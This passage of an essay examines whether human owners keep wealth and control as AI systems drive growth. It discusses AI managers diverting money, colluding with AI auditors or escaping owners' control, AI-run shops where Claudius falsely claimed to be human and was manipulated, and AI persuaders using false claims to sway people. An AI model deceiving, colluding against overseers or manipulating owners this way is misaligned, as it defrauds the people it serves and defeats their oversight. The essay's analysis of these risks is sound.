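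Taxes did further damage. The estate duty of 1894 took at most 8% of a large fortune at death, but the top rate rose to 40% by 1919 and 80% by 1949. Many families sold land in the years around the First World War, although historians disagree about how much of the country changed hands. Voters and ministers chose these taxes, and a family could have lost just as much to them in an economy that was not growing.

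Families that owned something besides farms often did better. The Grosvenors, the family of the Dukes of Westminster, owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, and are still among the richest families in Britain. Other families had coal under their land, or sold farms and bought shares. But selling land did not always protect a family's wealth. The Duke of Bedford reportedly put much of the money from selling his Covent Garden estate into Russian government bonds, a few years before the revolution made them worthless.

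The analogy fits our landowner, who holds a single old asset and may be slow to sell it, better than our shareholder, who already owns part of the new industries. Even for land, the outcome could be different this time. British farmland lost its scarcity because ships opened up new land overseas, but today's land may stay scarce if AI firms cannot easily build in deserts, at sea or in space.

Two other differences make the analogy look too comforting. First, the aristocrats had plenty of time. Landowners still made up about half of Britain's very richest people in the 1870s, a century after industrialisation began. An economy growing at 2% a year takes a hundred years to become seven times larger, but one growing at 30% a year takes less than eight years. Second, an aristocrat's children who inherited too little could become lawyers or bankers. In an economy where people's work earns almost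 nothing, a family that loses its capital can't recover by working.

Unlike the aristocrats, human owners could get investment advice from an AI that understood the new industries as well as anyone. If the advice were good and honest, much of the disadvantage that Millidge describes would disappear.

### Who keeps a share

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an argument about this kind of advice. If everybody has an equally good AI adviser, everybody earns about the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. Each person's share then stays where it was when people stopped earning wages.

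Shares would still change, because some people spend more than others. Suppose total wealth grows by 30% a year, and an owner also earns 30% but spends 5 percentage points of that return. Her wealth grows by 25% a year. After 20 years she is 1.25^20, or about 87, times richer, while total wealth is 1.30^20, or about 190, times larger, so she has about 46% of her original share. If she started with 400,000 dollars, she now has about 35 million and can spend 1.7 million a year. She would not feel poor, but compared with somebody who had saved everything, she could bid less than half as much as she could at the start.

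In this example, her spending rises with her wealth. If she spent a steady 20,000 dollars a year, she would do much better. With starting wealth V, a return r equal to the growth of the economy, and fixed yearly spending C, the fraction of her original share that she keeps in the long run is

1 − C/(r × V)

An owner with 400,000 dollars, a 30% return and spending of 20,000 dollars has 83% of her return left to reinvest. If she has 4 million dollars and spends the same amount, she has 98% left. If she has 66,667 dollars, her spending uses up the whole return and her wealth never grows. Anyone who starts with less than that eventually runs out. The simplest reason why starting rich helps so much is that basic needs cost about the same whatever a person owns, so they take up a larger part of a small fortune.

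The formula assumes that her needs don't become more expensive. Suppose instead that she buys the same food, energy and other goods that take a lot of land to produce at the start of each year. They cost 10,000 dollars the first time, and their price rises by 30% a year along with the economy. Each year's purchases then cost her another 2.5% of her original share. Although she earns 30% a year on her savings and buys nothing else, she has nothing left after 40 years. Her relative wealth matters after all, because the things she needs to live are the scarce ones.

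Trammell and Patel similarly argue that wealth ends up with the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. If the rich also have access to better investments, even fewer people end up with the wealth.

They set the right amount of risk with the Kelly rule, a formula for choosing how much to stake in order to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of doubling the money put into it and a 40% chance of losing it all. The Kelly rule says to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, and the fortune then typically grows by about 2% a round. Staking 5% is safer, but growth is only about 0.9%. Staking half has a higher average payoff, but the typical fortune shrinks by more than 3% a round, because a 50% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss. Over a long enough time, people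 who roughly follow the Kelly rule end up with nearly all the wealth.

Trammell and Patel give different advice to people who are not yet rich but want a noticeable share of the future. They say these people should take unusually large risks, even though they will probably go bust, because they have no other hope of catching up. This advice makes sense for someone who cares only about relative wealth, but our four owners would be foolish to follow it because they need their assets to live on.

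A fortune can also shrink as it passes to heirs. If a tycoon has four children, each of them has four, and the fortune is split equally, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that this won't reduce inequality much if some rich families choose not to split their fortunes. Trammell and Patel worry more about spending, since an heir who squanders the family's capital could never earn it back by working. They expect more families to use trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital quickly. The fee tail, an older device they mention, kept land in a family by preventing the heir from disposing of it.

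In Britain, arrangements of this kind, called family settlements, protected many estates from reckless heirs, but they also made it hard to sell farmland while it was still expensive. Parliament loosened the rules in 1882, when rents were already falling. An owner who wants her share to last therefore needs to stop her heirs from spending the capital while leaving them free to reinvest it in something new.

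### Whether ordinary investors can buy the fastest-growing firms

To earn the same returns as large investors, small investors also need access to the same investments. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy on a stock exchange, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value, since only large investors can pay experts to examine a private firm. For example, they write that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI, but an American could not buy it directly through a workplace pension account.

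That example is out of date. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and raised 75 billion dollars, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November and raised 81.3 billion. Google and Meta have been public companies for years. Of the best-known American developers, only OpenAI is still private. It filed to list in June but has postponed until the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

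Small investors could buy into Anthropic only late and in small amounts. The company sold about 980 million shares, or about 7% of the company, at 83 dollars each, valuing it at about 1.1 trillion dollars, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, as Revell reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), so they could buy at most about 1.5% of Anthropic at the offer price. Trading opened 34% higher, at 111.50 dollars, but the price had fallen to about 95 by 2:20 that afternoon, according to CBS News. Founders, employees and private investors had already received most of the gain as the company's value rose from nothing to a trillion dollars.

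Some of it had also reached ordinary shareholders indirectly. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each own more than 100 billion dollars' worth of Anthropic. A broad share fund holds both companies, so our shareholder owned a small part of Anthropic before it was listed.

For now, the listings are evidence against one part of Millidge's argument, that the newcomers in a boom would need little outside money. Exame reports that Anthropic has committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that OpenAI has struggled to raise even 20 billion from private investors. Companies that need sums like these have good reason to sell shares to the public. This could change if computing became cheap, or if AI firms grew profitable enough to pay for their own expansion. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people came to own nearly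 everything, few firms would bother to go public for "everyone else's nickels".

### When the other owners are AI systems

Suppose machines and buildings earn 1,000 a year in total, and AI systems own 60% of them. People then receive 400, exactly as they would if foreigners owned the 60%. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for the income of a country's people and how evenly they share it, it makes no difference whether the missing gains go abroad or to autonomous AI. They write human income from physical capital, before tax, as

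(1 − ζ) × r × K

where K is the stock of physical capital, r is what each unit earns in a year and ζ is the fraction that outsiders own. If ζ rises, measured inequality among people may even fall, because there is less capital income for them to share unequally. But they have less income in total, so the improvement is nothing to celebrate.

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property and both sides accumulate capital. They expect the human share of the economy to shrink towards zero because human thinking becomes a negligible part of all thinking. This doesn't quite follow from their production function, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines rather than software. If people and AI systems then earned the same return on their machines and reinvested the same fraction of it, ζ would stay constant.

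The human share would vanish only if AI systems saved more or invested better than people, and both seem likely. A person has to eat, and most people want to enjoy their money, while an AI system could reinvest everything left over after paying for power and repairs. Trammell and Patel's rule that the most patient savers end up owning nearly everything would then favour AI systems over any human family. Trammell and Patel avoid this conclusion by treating AI systems as capital that people own and pass down. But even in the dual economy, people with enough capital could keep most of their share by holding their spending steady as their wealth grows, as the owner with 4 million dollars did, provided they earn returns as high as the AI systems do.

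### What the four owners have after 20 years

The table applies the same case to the four owners. Total wealth grows by 30% a year, so after 20 years an owner needs about $76 million to keep her original share. The homeowner lives in her house, and the others spend the cash their assets pay them.

| Owner | Assumption | Wealth after 20 years | Part of original share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | The house still sells for its old price | $400,000 | 0.5% |
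| Landowner | Land prices rise by 10% a year | $2.7 million | 3.5% |
| Landowner | Land prices keep up with the economy | $76 million | 100% |
| Shareholder | The fund earns 30% and she spends 2 points | $56 million | 73% |
| Shareholder | The fund earns 25% and she spends 2 points | $25 million | 33% |
| Bondholder | Buyers want a 30% return | $78,000 | 0.1% |

One advantage the landowner has over the shareholder is that she can spend all her rent and still own every acre, since land doesn't wear out. Whether she keeps her share of the economy depends entirely on the price of land, which she can't influence.

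The two rows for the shareholder show how much unequal access might reduce her share. If new private firms took enough of the growth to cut her fund's return from 30% to 25%, she would lose more than half of the share she would otherwise have kept. She would still be more than 60 times richer than she is now, so the loss would matter mainly if she wanted influence or had to compete for scarce land.

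The bondholder could do far better by investing his 16,000 dollars of interest each year at 30%. After 20 years those savings alone would come to about 10 million dollars, or 13% of his original share. But he has only the interest to live on.

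## Check whether the owner controls the asset

Our shareholder ends up with $56 million only if the companies in her fund earn 30% a year and use the profits to benefit shareholders like her. She cannot make them do this by herself. A share is a claim on a company, not on its machines, so somebody who owns 1% of a company with 100 data centres can't take possession of one or decide who rents it.

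### What shareholders and managers can decide

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the law puts the board of directors in charge of the business, and the board appoints managers to run it. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large changes, such as a merger. They receive dividends if the board declares them, they can sue directors who break their duties, and they can sell their shares. Managers decide nearly everything else, including what to build, whom to hire and what to charge.

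Shareholders' rights are weaker than they sound. Amazon paid no dividend for more than 25 years after its listing, and no ordinary shareholder could force it to pay one. Courts rarely second-guess a board that acted honestly and took reasonable care, even if its decision was bad. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company, so a small investor who wins gets almost none of the money. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block such suits by shareholders whose combined stake is below a set level, which can be as high as 3%, or $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion.

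Managers also want things that the owners would not pay for. If a manager owns the whole company and spends $1 million of its money on a private jet, she loses the full million. If she owns 1%, she loses $10,000, so she will want the jet if it is worth more than that to her. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The agent acts for someone else, the principal, who has different interests and can't see everything the agent does.

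The shareholder has little reason to check on the managers herself. Suppose 2% of her fund, or $8,000, is in a company whose managers waste 1% of its value. The waste costs her $80, which is less than she would pay an accountant to find it. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the waste costs all its owners together $10 billion. Other people do most of the checking for her. Auditors examine the accounts, large investors press for changes, rivals take over badly run companies, and boards pay managers partly in shares. Plenty of waste remains, but people who own a little of everything have done well for a century. An owner can live comfortably without much control if somebody competent checks for her.

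### When the managers are AI systems

Millidge thinks AI managers would leave investors with even less control than they have now. In his view, investors today can do little more than prevent the worst abuses, because managers know the company better and care about it far more than investors with small stakes in hundreds of firms. AI managers could also be smarter and faster than any board and coordinate better with one another. Many would run new kinds of business that human investors barely understand. Millidge concludes that people could lose practical control of the economy while still owning most of it on paper.

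An AI manager's speed alone makes a board's work harder. If the manager makes 1,000 decisions a day and the board meets every two months, the directors have about 60,000 new decisions to consider at each meeting.

An auditor does not have to check every transaction. If the manager diverts money in one of every 1,000 transactions, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding a diversion, and one who checks 3,000 has a 95% chance. AI auditors could check every transaction, but they would also have to recognise a diversion. Auditors can usually find a payment to a fake supplier if they investigate enough. Paying a real supplier 5% too much in return for a later favour can look like an ordinary purchase.

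The owner could hire an AI adviser as capable as the manager to judge such payments for her. This is probably the most practical reply to Millidge, because it narrows the gap in knowledge without requiring people to become cleverer. But the adviser has to be independent of the manager. Two copies of the same system may overlook the same things, and an adviser that colludes with the manager is worse than having no adviser.

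Courts look like a weaker safeguard. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that directors should be free to rely on an algorithm while they have good-faith reasons to trust it, as they already may with a human subordinate. Accountants aren't expected to check a calculator's results by hand. Similarly, once an AI manager is plainly better than any human checker, a director might fulfil her legal duty by confirming that the software is up to date. If the system then lost a large sum, shareholders could not sue her for carelessness. They could sue the company, but because they own it, any damages would come out of their own money.

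AI managers might also have fewer conflicts with owners than human managers do, because an AI system has no use for perks such as a private jet. If developers could build one that cared only about the owners' returns, its speed and knowledge would benefit the owners. This would answer Millidge completely, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a system's goals come from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no person fully controls or observes them. Even if developers could make a system loyal, the founders and directors who choose it may prefer one that is loyal to them.

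### What happened when AI systems ran shops

The start-up Andon Labs has put AI systems in charge of several small businesses to test what they can do. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge and a checkout tablet. According to The Decoder, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which said that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into giving steep discounts and selling tungsten cubes, a novelty item, at a substantial loss. It also claimed at one point to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

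Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect money before placing an order. The overseers also made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

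Anthropic also tried something close to an AI auditor by appointing a second AI system, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two systems stopped discussing business and had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect from two systems built on the same model. This is a reason to use a different model as a checker, although Anthropic did not test whether that would have been stricter.

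Claudius was also easy to mislead about who was in charge. After a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the overseers had to take the post back. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

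In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose most of the stock and hired two employees. It failed to schedule either of them for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute (SFist, *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). Visitors found many candles and no price tags (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026).

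After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent was $30,000, and many new shops lose money at first, so the loss does not prove that a human manager would have done better. The staff's experience is more informative. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. It responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries", and it posted one employee's salary where the others could read it. Slashdot reports that a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop in September.

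Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent called Mona that was built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in about its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Mona arranged the electricity, the suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. One of the researchers suspects that it forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text it could process at once. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

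The people responsible for these businesses noticed the mistakes because the mistakes were obvious and somebody was looking. Staff saw the eggs arrive, researchers read the agents' messages, and Claudius could not make a purchase without checking with a human. No fund investor watches a company so closely. The experiments also show a different problem from the one that worries Millidge. The shop lost money because its manager was too generous, not because it was stealing. Anthropic suspects that its systems made bad deals because training had made them too eager to help whoever was asking.

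More capable systems will probably stop buying eggs for a café that can't cook them. Owners would then earn more but see fewer obvious signs that something else was wrong.

### Who may hold title today

The AI Luna legally owns nothing, although Andon Market's website calls the store San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and attributes its motto to "Luna, Owner". People signed the lease and helped with the permits, and Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff, according to SFist.

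American law allows people and legal entities, such as companies and trusts, to hold title to property. An AI system is neither, so it can't hold a bank account or a deed in its own name. It can't sit on a company's board either, because Delaware requires every director to be human, and Fagan finds the same restriction across the American states.

The rules for limited liability companies may let a program control a company that has no owner. A person could set up a company, sign an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Under a model law that several states have adopted, a company without members dissolves after 90 days. Fagan argues that the founding agreement can probably override this limit, though he calls the result uncertain. New York allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. Arbel and colleagues point out that Wyoming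 and Tennessee already recognise organisations that people govern through software.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, marrying, or serving as company directors or officers. The bill went to a House committee that autumn and will lapse if it has not passed when the legislative session closes at the end of 2026.

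Laws like these would stop an AI system from openly building up its own wealth, which would block the main leak that Millidge describes. They would do less to give owners control, because an AI system can run a company without being a director if the human directors sign whatever it recommends.

### Two proposals for systems that act on their own

Even if AI systems can't own property, the law still has to settle which person owns what an autonomous system earns. In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent builds an AI system to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the system uses some of its discoveries to set up a second business selling medical software. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns a system that another system created without instructions. Fagan disagrees, because a system with no owner could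 escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it.

Fagan would give Parent all of the new business under accession, the old rule that the owner of a cow also owns her calf. He reasons that a company will invest less in building its systems if it expects to lose part of what they produce.

If nobody can trace the system to its maker, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it is running. A system on a private server that outsiders can't reach would belong to whoever uses the server. A system on a large cloud service would belong to the first person to take control of it by breaking its encryption, much as a hunter may keep a wild animal he catches. If it costs $70,000 to capture a system worth $50,000, nobody will try without a reward of at least $20,000, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer bounties. They could also offer bounties for capturing systems that hack or commit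 fraud.

These rules would give most autonomous systems a human owner, but an owner can't claim an asset she doesn't know about. Parent earns nothing from the medical business until it learns that the business exists. The race to capture untraceable systems would also favour firms with the best code-breaking AI, and our four owners would be unlikely to win it.

Arbel and colleagues want AI systems' dealings to be traceable from the start. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. The owner would put her name on a public register and give an AI manager a secret digital key. Anyone who deals with the manager could check within a fraction of a second that the key belongs to that company. The manager could also give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and cancel them later. Each transaction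 would leave a record of who authorised it. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI systems to act through A-corps when they deal with the public.

The main purpose of an A-corp is to make AI systems answerable for harm. An AI manager needs the company's money and computing power to pursue any goal, so it has a reason to obey laws if breaking them would mean losing those assets. It also has a reason to keep the company's key away from AI systems with other goals. Companies that guard their keys badly would go broke, and Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue the goals of their senior AI managers. This should reassure people who trade with an A-corp more than it reassures the owner, because the managers may not share her goals.

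Arbel and colleagues recognise this difficulty. An owner who dislikes what the manager is doing might take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. If the company is doing well, she might instead pay the manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals. Suppose the company earns 100 a year under this manager and would earn 80 under a replacement that wanted no salary. She should keep the manager as long as its salary is below 20. But she can threaten to dismiss it only if she can cancel its key herself, because if only the manager can move the money, she needs its cooperation to dismiss it.

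A-corps might also speed up humanity's gradual loss of control, because companies run by AI systems could accumulate a growing share of the economy's wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will earn somebody a great deal of money anyway, and without A-corps much of it may go to the few companies that build the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Arbel and colleagues suggest that such a tax might discourage less work than a tax on people, because AI systems may not value leisure. Voters could also keep AI systems out of critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only while its record is good.

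They give a separate answer to the fear that an AI manager might behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on people. Courts could seize a misbehaving A-corp's assets. A lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal system they profit from.

The comparison with today's arrangements is fair, and a public register of every transaction would make an auditor's job much easier. But much of the reply is about how to share out money, not who controls the assets. The proposal relies on voters and courts to restrain AI managers where owners can't, so its success depends on how well governments enforce it.

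### A field and a fund share

The landowner can see what is happening to her land. If a solar company leases her 435 acres, she can drive out and count the panels, and if it stops paying, she can go to court to end the lease. With a fixed rent of $184 an acre, she only has to check that about $80,000 arrives each year, but if the lease gives her 5% of the revenue instead, she has to trust the company's figures.

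The fixed rent is easy to check because it never changes, but that also means it shrinks quickly as a share of a growing economy. The owner could ask for a rent tied to something public that the tenant doesn't control, such as the wholesale price of electricity. Part of her income could then rise without her having to trust anybody's accounts.

The shareholder is much further from the machines that earn her money. Her broker records that she owns part of a fund. The fund owns shares in hundreds of companies, usually through a central depository that holds them in its own name, and the fund's manager generally votes those shares. Each company's board appoints the people or AI systems that run it. If each of five parties along this chain keeps 1% of the income it receives, 95% reaches the shareholder. If each keeps 5%, she receives 77%, and she would have to investigate all five to find out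 where the rest went.

The shareholder can sell more easily than the landowner, which protects her against a single badly run fund or company. It doesn't help if AI managers everywhere are diverting money in the same way, because she has nowhere better to invest and buyers will pay less once they find out. Selling also does little to deprive the company of anything it needs, since it keeps the same machines when her shares change hands, whereas a tenant loses the use of the field if the landowner refuses to renew the lease.

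| Owner | What the owner can check directly | What the owner can withhold | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | The state of the house | The house | Nobody while she lives there, or an agent if she lets it through one |
| Landowner | How the tenant uses the land and whether the rent arrives | The land, once the lease ends | The tenant, if the rent depends on its revenue |
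| Shareholder | Dividends and the share price | Almost nothing that a company needs | Her broker, the fund and every company's managers |
| Bondholder | Whether each payment arrives | Nothing, because he has already lent the money | The government |

The bondholder gave up control when he made the loan. As a bondholder, he can't vote on how the government spends the money or demand it back early. In return, he doesn't need to audit any accounts, since a missed payment is obvious.

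The homeowner has the most control, but her asset is unlikely to grow with the economy. If she sold the house and bought into the fund, she would have to pay rent from dividends that reach her only if several layers of managers pass them on.

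## Check whether the owner can get fair terms from a more capable trading partner

The homeowner has the most control of the four owners, but she could still lose her house by signing the wrong contract. Simon Lermen, who writes about the risks of AI, raised this objection in 2026 against people who expect to live off their shares once AI systems surpass humans. He argued that even an AI that respected property law could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything over, because people would be far too stupid to trade with it as equals. Lermen also thinks such an AI would have little reason to respect human ownership, but his objection about contracts doesn't depend on theft.

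Lermen doesn't explain how the signing would happen. A buyer needs more than cleverness to get a house cheaply. The owner might not know what the house is worth, or the buyer might talk her into a deal she would otherwise refuse. She might also misunderstand the contract, or need money too soon to wait for a better offer. The details matter because different protections help with each of these problems.

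### Four ways to get a bad deal

In the earlier example, the firm would earn 100 on the owner's plot and only 40 anywhere else, and an equal split gave a rent of 31. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the firm could earn 90 on another plot. She then thinks it will pay no more than 10, so she is happy to accept 6. She loses 25 a year, and the firm doesn't have to lie to her, only keep quiet about its other options.

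Persuasion can hurt even an owner who knows what her asset is worth. The shareholder can look up the price of her fund at any time, but a friendly, well-informed chatbot might still talk her into swapping it for shares in a start-up that soon fails.

A large loss can be hard to spot in a short contract clause. Suppose the landowner leases her fields to a solar company for a good rent, and the lease allows the company to buy the land at any time in the next 20 years for 400,000 dollars, its price today. If land prices rise by 10% a year, the company could pay 400,000 dollars at the end of that period for land worth about 2.7 million. She might understand every word of the clause without realising how much she was giving away.

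An owner in a hurry can do badly even if she understands everything. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both. Suppose that a dollar next round is worth d dollars now to the owner and f dollars now to the firm. If the firm makes the first offer, its share of the gain from the deal is

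(1 − d)/(1 − d × f)

In the original example of the plot, the gain was 8. If d and f are both 0.99, the firm gets about half of the gain and the rent is about 6. If the owner has overdue bills and d falls to 0.8, the firm gets 96% of the gain and the rent is 2.31. Nobody in the model is fooled, so she needs cash rather than better advice.

Shareholders and bondholders have an advantage here because they can sell at a public price that many traders set, to a buyer who doesn't know or care who they are. Every house and plot of land is different, so homeowners and landowners have to negotiate a price with a particular buyer.

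### Stronger AI agents against weaker ones

If an owner has an AI agent haggle for her, her result may depend on how good it is compared with the buyer's agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and properties). The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

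Zhu and colleagues tested what a weak agent costs its user by pairing DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, with three weaker models. They compared the resulting prices with those DeepSeek-R1 reached when it bargained with a copy of itself, using the 39 negotiations that every pair completed. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the sale of a $400,000 house.

| Weaker agent | Price when it sold | Price when it bought | Loss on selling the house |
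|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower | About 2% higher | $56,500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower | About 2% higher | $30,500 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower | About 1% higher | $27,800 |

Sellers lose much more than buyers do from using a weak agent, which is bad for people who plan to live by selling or renting out what they own. The weakest models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost about 8% of the time and exceeded its user's budget about 12% of the time. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget early and then paid more than the list price.

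In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their actual belongings, so real people stood to gain or lose. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received a $100 budget. The agents then bargained for a week in the company's chat software without asking anyone to approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the one that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. In two of the others, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. These gaps are 12% to 13% of the average price of about 20 dollars. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for 38 dollars in one version, and Opus sold it to the same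 buyer for 65 dollars in another.

The employees who had the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Anthropic asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred the deals Haiku made. Some of them may have liked the items better, but a person who sees only one market has no other price to compare hers with. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively didn't help. Sellers who did this got higher prices, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had chosen.

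Some evidence suggests that a more capable agent can be more generous. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 as the buyer left the seller more of the gain than smaller models did. When there was more money to divide, the smaller models took a larger share as buyers, while GPT-5.2's share stayed fairly steady. But this generosity may be a result of training, and a company whose business is buying land would have good reason to train its agents out of it.

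### How well AI systems persuade people

In these trials, AI agents bargained with each other, but an AI buyer might talk to the owner directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy, measured on a 100-point scale.

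The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to spend about eight hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI with a coaching tool, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

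The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

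The last experiment used real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who spoke to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who spoke to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

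When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but it is little comfort to a homeowner, because a buyer needs her to agree only once and she can't get her house back if she later changes her mind.

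A finding about 21 pence may not apply to the sale of a house. People may take more care over their life savings and ask a lawyer or a relative before signing. But a buyer could also spend months on a 400,000-dollar deal instead of ten minutes. None of the trials followed one owner through years of dealing with the same AI system. The system might treat her well to protect its reputation, or it might learn which arguments work on her.

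Repeated deals can also turn a modest disadvantage into a large one. Weak sellers in the first experiment lost about 9.5% on average. An owner who loses that much every time she sells one asset and buys another has about half of her wealth left after seven sales, while a landowner who sells once takes the loss only once. The trials suggest that ordinary differences between today's models can cost the weaker side a noticeable part of a deal. They don't show whether a vastly superhuman AI could take everything, as Lermen believes.

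### What happened to Native American land after 1887

Native Americans lost land they legally owned on a large scale after the General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act. Tribes had held most of their reservation land in common. Reformers believed that individual ownership would turn Native people into independent farmers, and settlers wanted the land left over after allotment. Senator Henry Teller had warned in 1881 that within 30 or 40 years the new owners would have lost their titles and would curse the people who claimed to be defending them.

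Under the act, officials divided reservations into private plots. The head of a family received 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and the state couldn't tax it. The government then declared the rest of the reservation "surplus", paid the tribe something for it and opened much of it to settlers.

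Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, according to figures that John Collier, head of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, gave Congress that year. By the usual estimates, about 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were "surplus" and other land that tribes ceded to the government. Individuals lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of the land they had received.

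The government therefore disposed of most of the land before any individual could own it, so individual owners did not lose it through bad bargains. The 27 million acres are better evidence for Lermen's objection, because the people who lost them had valid personal titles.

The 25-year trust was supposed to protect these owners while they gained experience, but in 1906 Congress let officials end it early by giving full title to anyone they judged "competent". From 1917 officials did this on a large scale, often judging competence by the owner's share of white ancestry, and they gave many people full title without being asked. An owner with full title could sell or mortgage the land, but she also had to pay property tax.

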